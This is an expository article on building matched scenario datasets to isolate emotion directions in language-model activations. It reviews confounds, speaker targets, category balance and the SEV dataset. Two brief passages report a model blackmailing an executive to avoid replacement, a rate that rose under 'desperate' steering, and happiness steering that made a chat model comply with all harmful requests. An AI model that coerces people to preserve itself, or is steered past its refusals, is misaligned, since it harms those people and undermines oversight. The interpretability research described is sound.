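# Building matched scenario datasets to isolate emotion in language model activations

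## What a contrastive emotion dataset is and what it must hold fixed

A contrastive emotion dataset is a collection of short texts that differ in the emotion they convey, such as a joyful and a sad version of the same event, or a frightening and a neutral one. To study how a language model represents emotion, researchers run the texts through it, record the numbers it computes for each, and compare them. They use the differences to derive a pattern that should represent joy or fear, which they can then use to monitor the model or change its behaviour. This method depends on the texts differing in emotion and little else, which is hard to arrange.

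*How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives "You receive an unexpected compliment from a friend" as a scenario for happiness and "Someone cuts in front of you in line without apologizing" as one for anger. A model's activations will differ between the two, and emotion may be part of the reason. But the scenarios also differ in topic (friendship and queueing), in grammatical subject (the reader and a stranger), and in almost all their wording. From this pair alone, nobody could tell which difference the activations reflect.

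She and her colleagues had ChatGPT write 1,500 such scenarios and drew 256 pairs at random for each experiment. Queues come up in only a few anger scenarios, so their influence mostly averages out over many pairs. Features that most anger scenarios share and most happiness scenarios lack, such as a stranger who breaks a rule, do not average out. A confound here is anything other than emotion that differs *systematically* between the emotion conditions. The prompt template adds another confound by naming the emotion before and after each scenario. The two halves of a pair therefore always contain different emotion words, and the researchers read the activations at the very end, just after the second mention. They were studying when in training a model becomes controllable, and a rough direction may be good enough for that, but not for showing what the direction represents.

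### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B model has 16 layers, and Google's Gemma 2 27B has 46. For every token, the model keeps a running list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. An activation is this list for one token at one layer. In Gemma 2 27B it has 4,608 entries, so one can picture it as a point in 4,608-dimensional space. Each token's activation also takes in information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the end of a sentence can reflect the whole sentence.

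To get one activation per text, researchers either take the last token or average over many tokens. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, averaged over each story from the 50th token onward, on the reasoning that the emotion should be apparent by then. An emotion direction, or emotion vector, is in its simplest form a subtraction:

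*direction = (average activation over happy items) − (average activation over sad items)*

With more than two emotions, researchers usually subtract the average over all of them, which is called centring. They can then project any new text's activation onto the direction by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the direction's length. The score measures how far the activation lies along the direction.

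A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "angry", from activations. Some researchers also call a direction a probe when they use it to score text. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs and look at how the output changes.

Reading an emotion out of a model and showing that the model uses it are separate tasks. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) computed eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Probes given only the scores on these eight directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% and 90.70% accuracy. The researchers then removed the emotion directions from the activations and had the models classify the tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions in a way that disturbed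 the activations equally. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about half a point and was not statistically significant after correction.

Neither probing nor steering exposes a confound on its own. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation is a sum of contributions from emotion, topic, style and so on. The subtraction above then gives

*direction = (difference in emotion) + (difference in average topic) + (difference in average style) + …*

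The later terms vanish only if topic and style are on average the same in both groups. If they are not, the direction will contain topic or style as well as emotion. A probe will still do well on new items that have the same imbalance, and steering will still shift the emotional tone, because emotion is part of the direction. Real activations also may not be simple sums of these terms. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) lists among its limitations both the assumption that emotions are straight directions and the chance that its vectors contain confounds.

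### Comparable internal states

The SEV dataset in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives one neutral scenario several outcomes. The paper describes its aim as eliciting "comparable internal states across emotions". Activations are comparable in this sense when researchers record them at the same position, in the same format and over the same content, so that emotion is the main difference between them.

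Emotion scores can depend strongly on where in the prompt activations are read. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight chat prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a sensible reply. They measured emotion scores at the punctuation ending the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Scores at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11. Scores at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than scores at the user's punctuation did (0.59). A comparison that mixed the two positions could therefore contrast a user's panic with the calm of the coming reply.

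The format to hold fixed includes the rest of the recording procedure. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared emotion vectors by how they arrange about 20 emotions relative to one another. With one fixed procedure, five model families agreed closely, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. When Jeong kept the model the same and varied eight choices in a procedure that has the model generate text, agreement dropped to between 0.02 and 0.03. Those choices included the token position, the layer and the chat template (the markers around each speaker's turn). Changing only the numerical precision, from 16-bit to 8-bit, gave a correlation of 0.215 in Mistral 7B and 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B. Two recordings of the same model can therefore disagree far more than recordings of two different models made with the same procedure.

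Some of the most closely matched content in this literature is in a set of prompts by Sofroniew and colleagues, in which a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain and only the number of milligrams changes. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a plain-language account of the same work, reports that the "afraid" score rises and the "calm" score falls as the dose becomes life-threatening. In another version, the user feels great and asks for more, and the 1,000 mg and 8,000 mg prompts differ by a single digit. Early layers show no clear difference between these two prompts, but late layers do, most sharply at the colon before the reply. Topic, style and speaker cannot explain this difference because they are the same in both prompts.

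In the ICML lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?*, Wang and colleagues write that differences in activations "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself". This claim is too strong because they process each text six times, each time with a different instruction about which emotion to express, so the inputs are not fully matched.

"State" here means a list of numbers at one position in a text, not a feeling. Khan and colleagues define emotion vectors as directions associated with labelled emotional content, not with subjective experience, and Anthropic writes that none of its results shows whether language models feel anything. The vectors in Claude track whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, whether it belongs to the user, the assistant or a person in a story, rather than following one character's mood over time. Matching scenarios more closely can strengthen the evidence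 that a direction represents the concept of fear, but it doesn't show whether the model feels fear.

### The confounds

The table gives one unmatched comparison for each of the main confounds.

| Confound | Unmatched comparison | What the direction may reflect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | All the anger items are about money, all the grief items about illness | Money and illness |
| Emotion words | "She was furious about the delay" against "She noted the delay" | The word "furious" |
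| Length and style | A vivid scene of ninety words against a flat sentence of ten | Descriptive detail |
| Intensity | Rage at a betrayal against faint sadness on a dull afternoon | Arousal |
| Narrator or character | "I lost my job" against "His neighbour won a prize" | Who has the experience |
| Prompt format | A chat message with turn markers against bare text | The markers |
| Text generator | One model writes the joyful stories, another the fearful ones | Each model's writing habits |
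| The situation itself | A break-in at night against a quiet evening at home | Danger, whether or not anyone fears it |

Emotion words have drawn the most explicit criticism. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) points out that when a probe separates "I am absolutely furious about this" from a neutral sentence, the model may have represented anger or only the word "furious", and the data fit both readings. The same doubt applies to later steps such as steering, where a "desperate" vector may push on desperation, on the vocabulary around the word, or on both. An earlier paper, *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), compares such a probe to a depression questionnaire that only catches patients who say "I am depressed".

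A plausible map of emotions does not show that a dataset has isolated emotion. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated part of the Claude study on Gemma 2 27B. The main axis of the emotion vectors correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). But much of the structure was already present in the static embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent tokens at the model's input regardless of the surrounding text. The valence correlation there was 0.48. For arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is), the correlation was only 0.18 in the embeddings, against 0.67 two thirds of the way through the model. A fair part of the valence pattern therefore doesn't depend on context, and a dataset with poor control of wording would probably produce it too.

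Most of these datasets now consist of text written by a language model, so the choice of that model is easy to overlook. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) had two models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from both models on both sets. The vectors tracked valence in all four combinations of model and story set, with peak correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. For arousal, the correlation with human ratings never rose above 0.21 in either model on the Apertus stories, but reached 0.45 and 0.41 on the Gemma stories. Since both models show the same gap, its cause must lie in the stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in dramatic intensity, but they did not check.

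*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with seven sources of stories and images. It compared the relations among six emotions on a scale where 1 means the same structure. The median was 0.99 for different models on the same source and 0.90 for the same model on different sources. On a second measure the gap was wider, 0.95 against 0.66. The sources include photographs of faces, and one face collection accounts for much of the largest change, so the differences between sources reflect more than writing habits. Because changing the source can change the results, Hollowell kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the story writer even though the model under study was Gemma. The results therefore describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude writes it.

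Matching cannot remove the last factor in the table, unlike the others, because a writer who wants to change the emotion without naming it has to change what happens. Even the Tylenol prompts, which differ in one digit, differ in danger as well as in fear. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that emotion vectors may be partial views of how a model represents situations, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether the damage is reversible. People describe such situations in emotional language, so the situations and the emotions occur together in the training text, and a "desperation" vector could represent an agent running out of options.

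### From contrast pairs to emotion datasets

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out the basic method in *Representation Engineering*. They placed short texts in a fixed template, recorded activations, took the differences between pairs and extracted the main direction along which those differences vary. They also noted that pairing can work better when the two texts are alike except for the target concept. Their own emotion data did not follow this advice. GPT-4 wrote more than 1,200 brief scenarios for six emotions, avoiding telltale emotion words, but the scenarios did not share situations. In one, a street musician plays your favourite song; in another, a worm turns up in your apple. Steering towards happiness with the resulting direction still raised the compliance of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B with harmful requests from 0% to 100%. The compliment and queue scenarios, from two years later, are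 also unmatched.

Researchers began to treat emotion as a subject of its own in 2025. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, Tak and colleagues (2025) trained emotion probes layer by layer on several models, using descriptions of events. Keeman objects that these descriptions often contain the emotion's name. SEV, which has matched outcomes, followed in October 2025, and Keeman's vignettes, which contain no emotion words, followed in March 2026. In April, Sofroniew and colleagues balanced topics across a much larger set of 205,200 stories, with 12 for each of 171 emotions on each of 100 topics. Their study quickly became the reference point, but of eight later papers that Hollowell surveyed, only one follows its extraction protocol and none reproduces the whole pipeline. Given Jeong's results, these differences make the papers' numbers hard to compare.

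## Choosing which emotional state and which categories to elicit

Before writing scenarios, researchers have to decide whose emotion they should convey and which emotions to include. Careful matching cannot make up for a poor choice. "Fear" might mean a character's fear in a story, the fear most people would feel during a break-in, a user's fear in a chat, or a frightened tone the model adopts on request. Datasets often mix these, and a direction computed from the mixture is hard to interpret.

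### Four targets

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to write stories about "a character who is feeling" a given emotion without using the emotion's name or direct synonyms. In one "afraid" story, a man drops his coffee cup when he learns that his partner has been studying Russian, the language in which he has been voicing his doubts about the relationship. A direction derived from such stories can support claims about how the model represents fear in people it reads about. Researchers have to test in chats whether the same direction matters when the model answers a user.

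Other items describe only a situation and leave the reader to infer the emotion. In one prompt, a user writes "There's someone trying to break into my apartment right now" and adds that their phone is almost dead. Many such items together can support the claim that the model connects events with the emotions they usually cause. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote twelve of these prompts to test their vectors rather than to compute them. All twelve, including the break-in and an eviction, raised the "loving" score at the colon before the reply, which fits the Assistant's habit of replying with empathy. So even when a prompt is meant to evoke fear in a person, the scores at that colon also reflect the coming reply.

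In a dialogue, the user and the Assistant can each express an emotion. A suitable prompt asks for a conversation between an excited person and a melancholy AI, with both emotions evident from the wording but never named. Directions from dialogues can show whose emotion the model is tracking if the two speakers' emotions vary independently. If every anxious user in the dataset is paired with a soothing Assistant, researchers can't separate the user's anxiety from the Assistant's soothing tone.

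Researchers can also instruct the model to express an emotion, for example with "Reply to this message as if you were furious." Wang and colleagues do this with the SEV texts. The resulting direction can support claims about how the model produces an angry tone on request, and it is a natural choice for controlling output. But it may also reflect the instruction itself, including the word "furious", and it doesn't show that the model would represent anger without being asked.

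### The present speaker and the other speaker

Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues with randomly assigned emotions to find out how Claude distinguishes between two speakers. They averaged activations separately over the human's turns and the Assistant's turns, grouping them by either the human's emotion or the Assistant's. This gives four vectors for anger: one from each speaker's turns when the Assistant is angry, and one from each speaker's turns when the human is angry.

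The vectors grouped by whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker. The vector for an angry Assistant on the Assistant's turns was much like the vector for an angry human on the human's turns. The vectors for the emotion of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. The cosine similarity between the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors, however, was close to zero. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) Replacing the human and the Assistant with two generic characters gave the same pattern. The researchers found no direction reserved for the Assistant's own emotions, though they can't rule one out.

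Labeling a whole conversation "angry" because the user is angry, then averaging over all its tokens, blends two nearly perpendicular directions. Story vectors are closer to the present-speaker vectors. Their scores on the twelve situation prompts agreed fairly well (a mean R² of 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement), but much less well for "calm" and "loving".

The other-speaker vectors also seem to include a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. Claude offered reassurance when the researchers steered its answer to "Hi, Claude." with the vector for a frightened other speaker, and apologised when they used the vector for an angry one. The present-speaker vectors closest to "the other speaker is angry" are "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosine similarities of about 0.33 to 0.36. A direction labelled "the user is angry" may therefore partly represent an apology.

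Some of this could come from the dataset. The researchers assigned the emotions at random, but they point out that the model writing the dialogues may portray a pair of emotions more convincingly when it fits expectations, such as an angry person and a sorry assistant. The emotions expressed in the dialogues may therefore not be independent, so it makes sense to rate each speaker's emotion separately before using them.

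### The emotion at a token and the search for a lasting mood

Claude's emotion vectors follow the emotion relevant at the current token, but the model can still retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentions that person again. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote 16 short texts in which two people have different emotions and a later sentence mentions both again. When the text returned to one person, the vector for that person's emotion became more active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

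The researchers also looked for a direction that would reflect a speaker's mood at every token. They wrote texts that open with a description of how a character feels. The character then shows the emotion, hides it, chats about something neutral, tells a story with a different emotion, or discusses somebody else's feelings. A classifier trained on all five kinds of text picked the right emotion out of 15 in 39% of held-out cases on neutral topics and in 71% to 83% of cases for the other four kinds. Guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

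This result did not carry over to ordinary documents, where scores were very low overall and the highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers suspect that the classifier learned quirks of its training data. For example, the opening description states the emotion outright, so the classifier may have picked up traces of that sentence. The model might still represent a lasting mood in a form that linear directions miss, or it might just retrieve the emotion when it becomes relevant.

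Sofroniew and colleagues also computed vectors for hidden emotions, using 100 dialogues for each of 210 combinations of hidden and displayed emotions. In one dialogue, Cameron has lost a promotion and is privately desperate, but stays calm with a colleague. The resulting "anger" vector responded to people saying that they were not angry, and the vectors had little in common with the story vectors of the same name. Steering towards hidden fear made a man facing a death threat reply, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." That direction seems to represent denying fear, although its label in the dataset was fear. Sofroniew and colleagues call these emotion deflection vectors. This result is a good reason to check what a direction responds to before naming it after the label.

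### Reading or generating

Researchers can record activations while the model reads a finished text or while it writes one. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write the stories, then recorded its activations as it read them. Presenting the same stories as told by the Assistant to a user gave very similar vectors.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports that emotion vectors are better separated when models generate stories than when they read prepared passages. For each of 20 emotions, the models either wrote ten stories or read three passages. Jeong measured separation by the average cosine similarity between the vectors, where lower is better. Generation gave the lower figure every time. The difference was large in SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct (0.357 against 0.665) and small in the base version of Llama 3.2 3B (0.633 against 0.668).

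Only seven model variants went through both procedures, although the paper describes a nine-model evaluation. The reported p = 0.007 for the advantage of generation comes from SmolLM2 alone. Jeong recomputed SmolLM2's separation leaving out one story at a time, which gave ten values, and one passage at a time, which gave three. The two groups did not overlap, and 0.007 is the smallest p-value possible in this kind of two-sided test with groups of ten and three. The values within each group also share much of their data, which violates the test's assumption of independent measurements. The consistent result across the seven variants is better evidence than the p-value.

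The reason for this advantage is still unclear, because Jeong read the activations halfway through the generated stories but at the last token of the passages. Better separation also doesn't guarantee a purer emotion signal. If a model writes its hostile stories about feuds and its grateful ones about gifts, the difference in plot will also separate the vectors.

Jeong re-examined the question in the later study of twelve models, using Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the two models that the earlier work had run at 8-bit precision. The table shows how similarly two procedures arrange the emotions.

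| What differs between the two procedures | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading at 16-bit against generation at 8-bit | 0.409 | 0.325 |
| Reading against generation, both at 16-bit | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Generation at 16-bit against generation at 8-bit | 0.215 | 0.527 |

Precision alone changes the results considerably, so the first row mixes two effects. These effects do not simply add up, since removing the difference in precision *lowered* the agreement in Mistral and barely raised it in Llama. The eight generation settings mentioned earlier mattered even more than precision. (The paper calls one side of that comparison 8-bit in the text and 16-bit in a caption, but only 16-bit fits its other figures.) The second row does not isolate the difference between reading and generation either, because the two procedures also differ in token position, layer and centring.

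Neither study isolates the effect of generating text rather than reading it. Reading is more practical for matched datasets because researchers can fix the wording, length and topic of a text in advance, whereas a model that writes its own joyful and fearful stories will vary all three. Generation makes more sense for studying how the model produces emotional text.

### Category sets and their balance

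The psychologist Paul Ekman proposed six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Robert Plutchik proposed eight: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. He arranged them on a wheel with opposites facing each other. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, has 27 emotion labels plus "neutral". Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The table sorts each set by valence.

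| Category set | Positive | Negative | Mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ekman's six | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Plutchik's eight | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| The 20 emotions in Jeong's first study | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| GoEmotions | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| The 171 words of Sofroniew and colleagues | 46 | 116 | 9 |

The last row is approximate because it relies on the ten clusters into which the researchers grouped their vectors, and a few words fit their clusters poorly. For example, "amazed" and "awestruck" are in a cluster of 41 words named "fear and overwhelm". The nine mixed words are in a cluster that includes both "proud" and "vengeful". Even so, about two thirds of the list is negative. Jeong's 20 emotions also lean negative, although Jeong chose them to cover every combination of high and low valence and arousal.

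If every category gets the same number of items, the dataset inherits the category list's balance of positive and negative emotions. With 100 items for each of Ekman's six emotions, 100 items are happy, 400 are negative and 100 are surprises that could be good or bad. Happiness is then the only positive emotion, so a direction for happiness can't be distinguished from one for pleasantness in general. Adding pride, gratitude and relief would help, as would dividing surprise into good and bad. The balance also affects the average activation that centring subtracts.

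Longer lists of emotions are harder to check. An automatic emotion classifier agreed with the intended label for 14 of Jeong's 15 passages about basic emotions such as happy and afraid, but for only 13 of 45 about finer ones. Jeong attributes the low agreement to the classifier, which has only seven categories, but a researcher who wants 171 emotions will need a better check. Longer lists also make dialogues more work, because 15 emotions make 210 ordered pairs of different emotions, while 171 would make 29,070.

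The alternative is to drop categories and rate each item for valence and arousal. How much information this loses depends on the behaviour under study. In Claude, the two main axes of the 171 emotion vectors roughly match valence and arousal, and they account for 26% and 15% of the variation among the vectors. The remaining variation includes much of the difference between fear and anger, since both are unpleasant and high in arousal.

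Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and measured how well each emotion vector predicted its preferences. This relationship had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion's valence. Valence was a poorer guide to blackmail. In a test where the model could threaten an executive to avoid replacement, steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, but steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both lowered it. "Desperate" and "sad" are both negative, so a dataset with only positive and negative items would not have shown that their effects differ.

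Psychologists often arrange emotions in a circle based on valence and arousal, with similar emotions side by side and opposites across from each other. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (Yamauchi and Aizawa, 2026) trained small add-on networks to arrange 12 emotions this way. With Llama-3.2-3B as the base model, agreement with the circle was 0.728, compared with 0.358 for training that only pushed the emotions apart. But a measure of how cleanly the texts grouped by emotion was lower, at 0.579 compared with 0.725. Neighboring emotions on a 12-emotion circle are only 30 degrees apart, while in a space with many dimensions all 12 can be at right angles to each other. The result suggests that a circle is a poor fit for fine distinctions, though it concerns what models can learn, not how they arrange emotions by themselves. The paper used "calmness" for the low-arousal end because no dataset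 had a preferred label such as "sleepy".

### Building valence and arousal axes

In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) start from emotion categories and derive the valence and arousal axes from them. They ran GoEmotions comments with a single emotion label through Llama 3.1 8B and took the activation at the last token. For each of the 27 emotions, they subtracted the average activation for neutral comments from the average for comments with that label. They also asked the model to rate the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal on a scale from −1 to +1, and averaged its ratings over three wordings of the question.

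To connect the vectors with the ratings, they found the main directions along which the 27 vectors vary, called principal components. Each emotion has a score on each component. A ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum while penalising large weights, then predicts the ratings from these scores by choosing the weights *b* that minimise

*Σ (rating − Σ b × component score)² + λ Σ b²*

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Adding up the components with these weights gives the valence axis. The same procedure gives the arousal axis, and a last step makes the two perpendicular.

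The first component alone correlated with valence at up to 0.89, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. With several components, the correlations rose to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. A regression on only 27 points can fit well by luck, so the test against human ratings of 44,728 English words is more informative. In that test, the valence axis correlated at 0.71 and the arousal axis at only 0.23. Sun and colleagues argue that arousal depends on context, which single words lack. That is plausible, and if it's right, scenarios should suit arousal better than word lists. But the Reddit comments aren't matched for topic or style, so the weak arousal axis may also partly reflect differences in both.

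In their experiments, steering the model towards either positive or negative valence also made its text more aroused, by 0.49 and 0.22 points respectively on a five-point scale, while steering along the arousal axis hardly changed valence. Strongly pleasant and strongly unpleasant language both tend to be more intense than neutral language. A contrast between emotional and neutral items will therefore usually include a difference in arousal, and a study of valence alone needs positive and negative items of equal intensity.

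### Matching the design to the question

| Research question | Target | Category set |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model have a general concept of an emotion? | A character's emotion, later tested in chats | A broad list with similar numbers of positive and negative words |
| Does it infer emotions that nobody states? | The emotion a situation would evoke | A few clearly different emotions, including several positive ones |
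| Whose emotion does it track in a chat? | User and Assistant emotions, varied independently | About 10 to 15 emotions, the same for both speakers |
| How does it produce an emotional tone on request? | Instructed expression | Ekman's six or Plutchik's eight, with added positive emotions |
| Do pleasantness and intensity change its behaviour? | A situation or a character | Valence and arousal ratings, with items spread over all four combinations |
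| Does a specific state, such as desperation, precede bad behaviour? | The present speaker's emotion, read on the Assistant's turns | The emotion itself, its close neighbours (such as fear) and its opposite (such as calm) |

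## Giving one scenario different outcomes: the SEV dataset

SEV (Scenario-Event with Valence) is a set of 480 short texts about everyday life, each with a neutral opening sentence followed by a good, neutral or bad outcome. The six emotions, such as happiness, anger and sadness, come from an instruction that Wang and colleagues gave the model along with each text, not from the events themselves.

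### Writing the scenarios and outcomes

A language model wrote the texts in two steps. It first produced 20 scenarios for each of eight themes: work, school, personal relationships, shopping, public services, health, housing and travel. Each scenario had to be one first-person sentence of 15 to 25 words that described a background or an activity without emotional words or value judgements.

For each of the 160 scenarios, the model then wrote three events. A positive event brings a clear benefit or success, a neutral one has a plain factual result, and a negative one involves a failure, loss, delay or "violation of expectation". The model was prompted to change as little as possible between the three versions, keeping the same subject, time and structure. The events also had to be within 20% of each other in length and contain no explicit emotion words.

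The prompt includes an example, whose scenario is "I submitted my weekly project report to my manager."

| Outcome | What happens next | Words in the original sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The manager praises the key points and invites the writer to present next week | 14 |
| Neutral | The manager notes the milestones and leaves the details for later | 12 |
| Negative | The manager finds the report below standard and wants it redone this week | 19 |

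All three events begin with "My manager", concern the same report and name no feeling. But the negative event is 58% longer than the neutral one, so the example doesn't follow the length rule it is meant to illustrate. The scenario is also too short, at nine words instead of the required minimum of 15. Models tend to imitate the examples in a prompt, so it would help to check the word counts of the results when reusing this one. At least one scenario in the finished dataset, about a brainstorming session for a product launch, has 15 words.

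The ban on emotion words also leaves in plenty of evaluative language. In the positive outcome of the brainstorming scenario, the team's ideas are "innovative" and "well-received" and lead to a "successful" launch plan. None of these words names an emotion, but many of the positive and negative events could probably be separated just by counting words. The negative events could also be more surprising than the positive ones, since only the negative events may violate an expectation.

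### The second factor

Wang and colleagues ran each event six times, each time with a different system message, which is a standing instruction that comes before the user's text. One version reads "Always reply in anger" and limits the reply to two sentences. The other five replace "anger" with sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. The user's message always contains only the scenario and the event.

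This makes 2,880 runs. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of the input, before the model wrote anything, so differences between the replies cannot affect it. The instruction can still affect the activation, because this token comes after both the instruction and the event.

The grid below shows the 18 runs for the report scenario. Each entry is an informal judgement of how well the emotion suits the outcome and is not part of the dataset.

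| Outcome | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and an invitation to present | Clashes | Clashes | Fits | Possible | Fits | Clashes |
| Details left for later | No cue | No cue | No cue | No cue | No cue | No cue |
| Report to be redone | Fits | Fits | Clashes | Fits | Possible | Possible |

Each row is a matched group that combines one text with six instructions, so its prompts differ by only a single word. Each column is also a matched group, with one instruction and three outcomes, but its prompts differ by a whole sentence, which varies in length and evaluative words. SEV therefore controls the emotion comparison much more tightly than the outcome comparison. The uneven lengths in the example don't affect comparisons within a row, because all six prompts contain the same event.

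The researchers computed the emotion directions using only comparisons within rows. For anger, they subtracted the average of the six runs in each row from that row's angry run, then averaged the results over all events. The outcomes still matter because they ensure that anger occurs with good news as often as with bad. A third of the angry runs respond to good news, so the "anger" direction is unlikely to represent only that somebody broke a rule, as it might in an unmatched dataset.

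An older and more common method is to write scenarios that suit the emotion, then ask for an emotional and a neutral reply to each. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* with 1,280 scenarios, 160 for each of Plutchik's eight emotions. In one anger scenario, the speaker's partner has spent much of their emergency fund without asking. Comparing the paired replies cancels out the scenario they share, as it does within SEV's rows. But every anger pair concerns a situation that would make people angry, so the data cannot show whether the anger direction depends on such situations.

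### What the outcomes can show without an instruction

A small experiment in the blog post *Do LLMs Actually Feel Happy For You?* varied only the outcome. It used 50 good-news and 50 bad-news prompts, each paired with a neutral version. For example, it paired "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with a sentence about receiving an email from the programme. The experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

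The experiment used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another to see how the output changes. Activations from the good-news or bad-news run were copied into the neutral run, one layer at a time. The output was scored by whether the model's next word leaned towards warm words such as "congratulations" or flat ones such as "noted". Good news and bad news pushed the output in opposite directions for 70% of the pairs in Llama and 84% in Qwen.

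This result doesn't establish the post's claim that the models do more than detect keywords. An activation copied from a sentence containing "rejected" may carry a trace of that word, in which case a keyword detector would also pass the test. The effect of bad news also peaked early, about 16% of the way through Llama's layers and 22% through Qwen's, which is at least as consistent with a response to individual words. The example pair isn't fully matched either, since only the good news mentions a "dream" programme.

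Even with better texts, varying the outcome can only separate good news from bad, not anger from sadness, because a rejected application could cause either. Researchers who want distinct emotions from fixed content need a second factor. In SEV, that factor is an instruction asking the model for a specific emotion.

### Results in Llama

Wang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct and repeated the experiments with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A language model judged whether each reply matched the target emotion. In the table, "instructed" is the share of replies on SEV that matched when the researchers asked for the emotion. "Steered" is the share that matched on a separate test set when they added the emotion direction instead of asking.

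| Emotion | Llama, instructed (%) | Llama, steered (%) | Qwen, instructed (%) | Qwen, steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 99.58 | 93.33 | 96.25 | 0.60 |
| Sadness | 99.38 | 96.04 | 84.38 | 4.90 |
| Happiness | 97.92 | 99.58 | 88.54 | 93.30 |
| Fear | 100.00 | 96.88 | 91.46 | 0.00 |
| Surprise | 97.29 | 67.71 | 90.42 | 92.60 |
| Disgust | 98.96 | 93.75 | 84.79 | 3.70 |
| Average | 98.85 | 91.22 | 89.31 | 32.52 |

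Llama followed the instruction in all but 33 of the 2,880 runs, while Qwen failed in about 308. This check is useful because activations recorded under "Always reply in fear" would be hard to interpret if the model didn't follow the instruction. It is safer to drop the whole row when a run fails, because leaving out only the failed runs would leave many rows with five emotions or fewer, and the row averages would no longer be comparable.

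Steering also worked well in Llama, except for surprise. The model expressed surprise in 97.50% of the test events when instructed to, so the events don't explain the failure. Surprise doesn't seem to be hard to steer in general, either. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) steered a smaller Llama model and got surprised replies 79.6% of the time, compared with 32.7% when the model was simply asked for surprise. Steering did poorly there on anger, with a success rate of 24.5%, compared with 55.1% for asking. Which emotion fails seems to depend a good deal on the method and on how the replies are scored.

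The researchers built SEV to look for "emotion circuits", small sets of neurons and attention heads that carry each emotion. They then stimulated these circuits and broke down the results by outcome. Stimulating the anger circuit made Llama sound angry in 98.75% of positive events, 98.12% of neutral ones and 97.50% of negative ones. The success rates for the other five emotions were at or near 100% for all three outcomes. This is good evidence that the intervention can make Llama sound angry without a bad event to be angry about.

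However, scores this close to 100% can hide a smaller influence of the event, because the judge decided only whether the tone matched, not how strong it was. A very strong push might also make the model sound furious regardless of what the user had written.

### The failure in Qwen

In Qwen, steering towards anger, sadness, fear and disgust almost never worked, while steering towards happiness and surprise worked more than 92% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model resist negative emotions. But Qwen replied angrily in 96.25% of runs when asked to, so the training would have to block anger from steering while allowing anger on request.

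The results for Qwen's emotion circuits, with the intervention at double strength, don't fit a general resistance to negative emotions either.

| Outcome of the event | Anger (%) | Sadness (%) | Happiness (%) | Fear (%) | Surprise (%) | Disgust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 7.50 | 31.87 | 100.00 | 31.87 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Neutral | 8.12 | 42.50 | 100.00 | 37.50 | 97.50 | 100.00 |
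| Negative | 39.38 | 95.62 | 60.00 | 52.50 | 86.88 | 100.00 |

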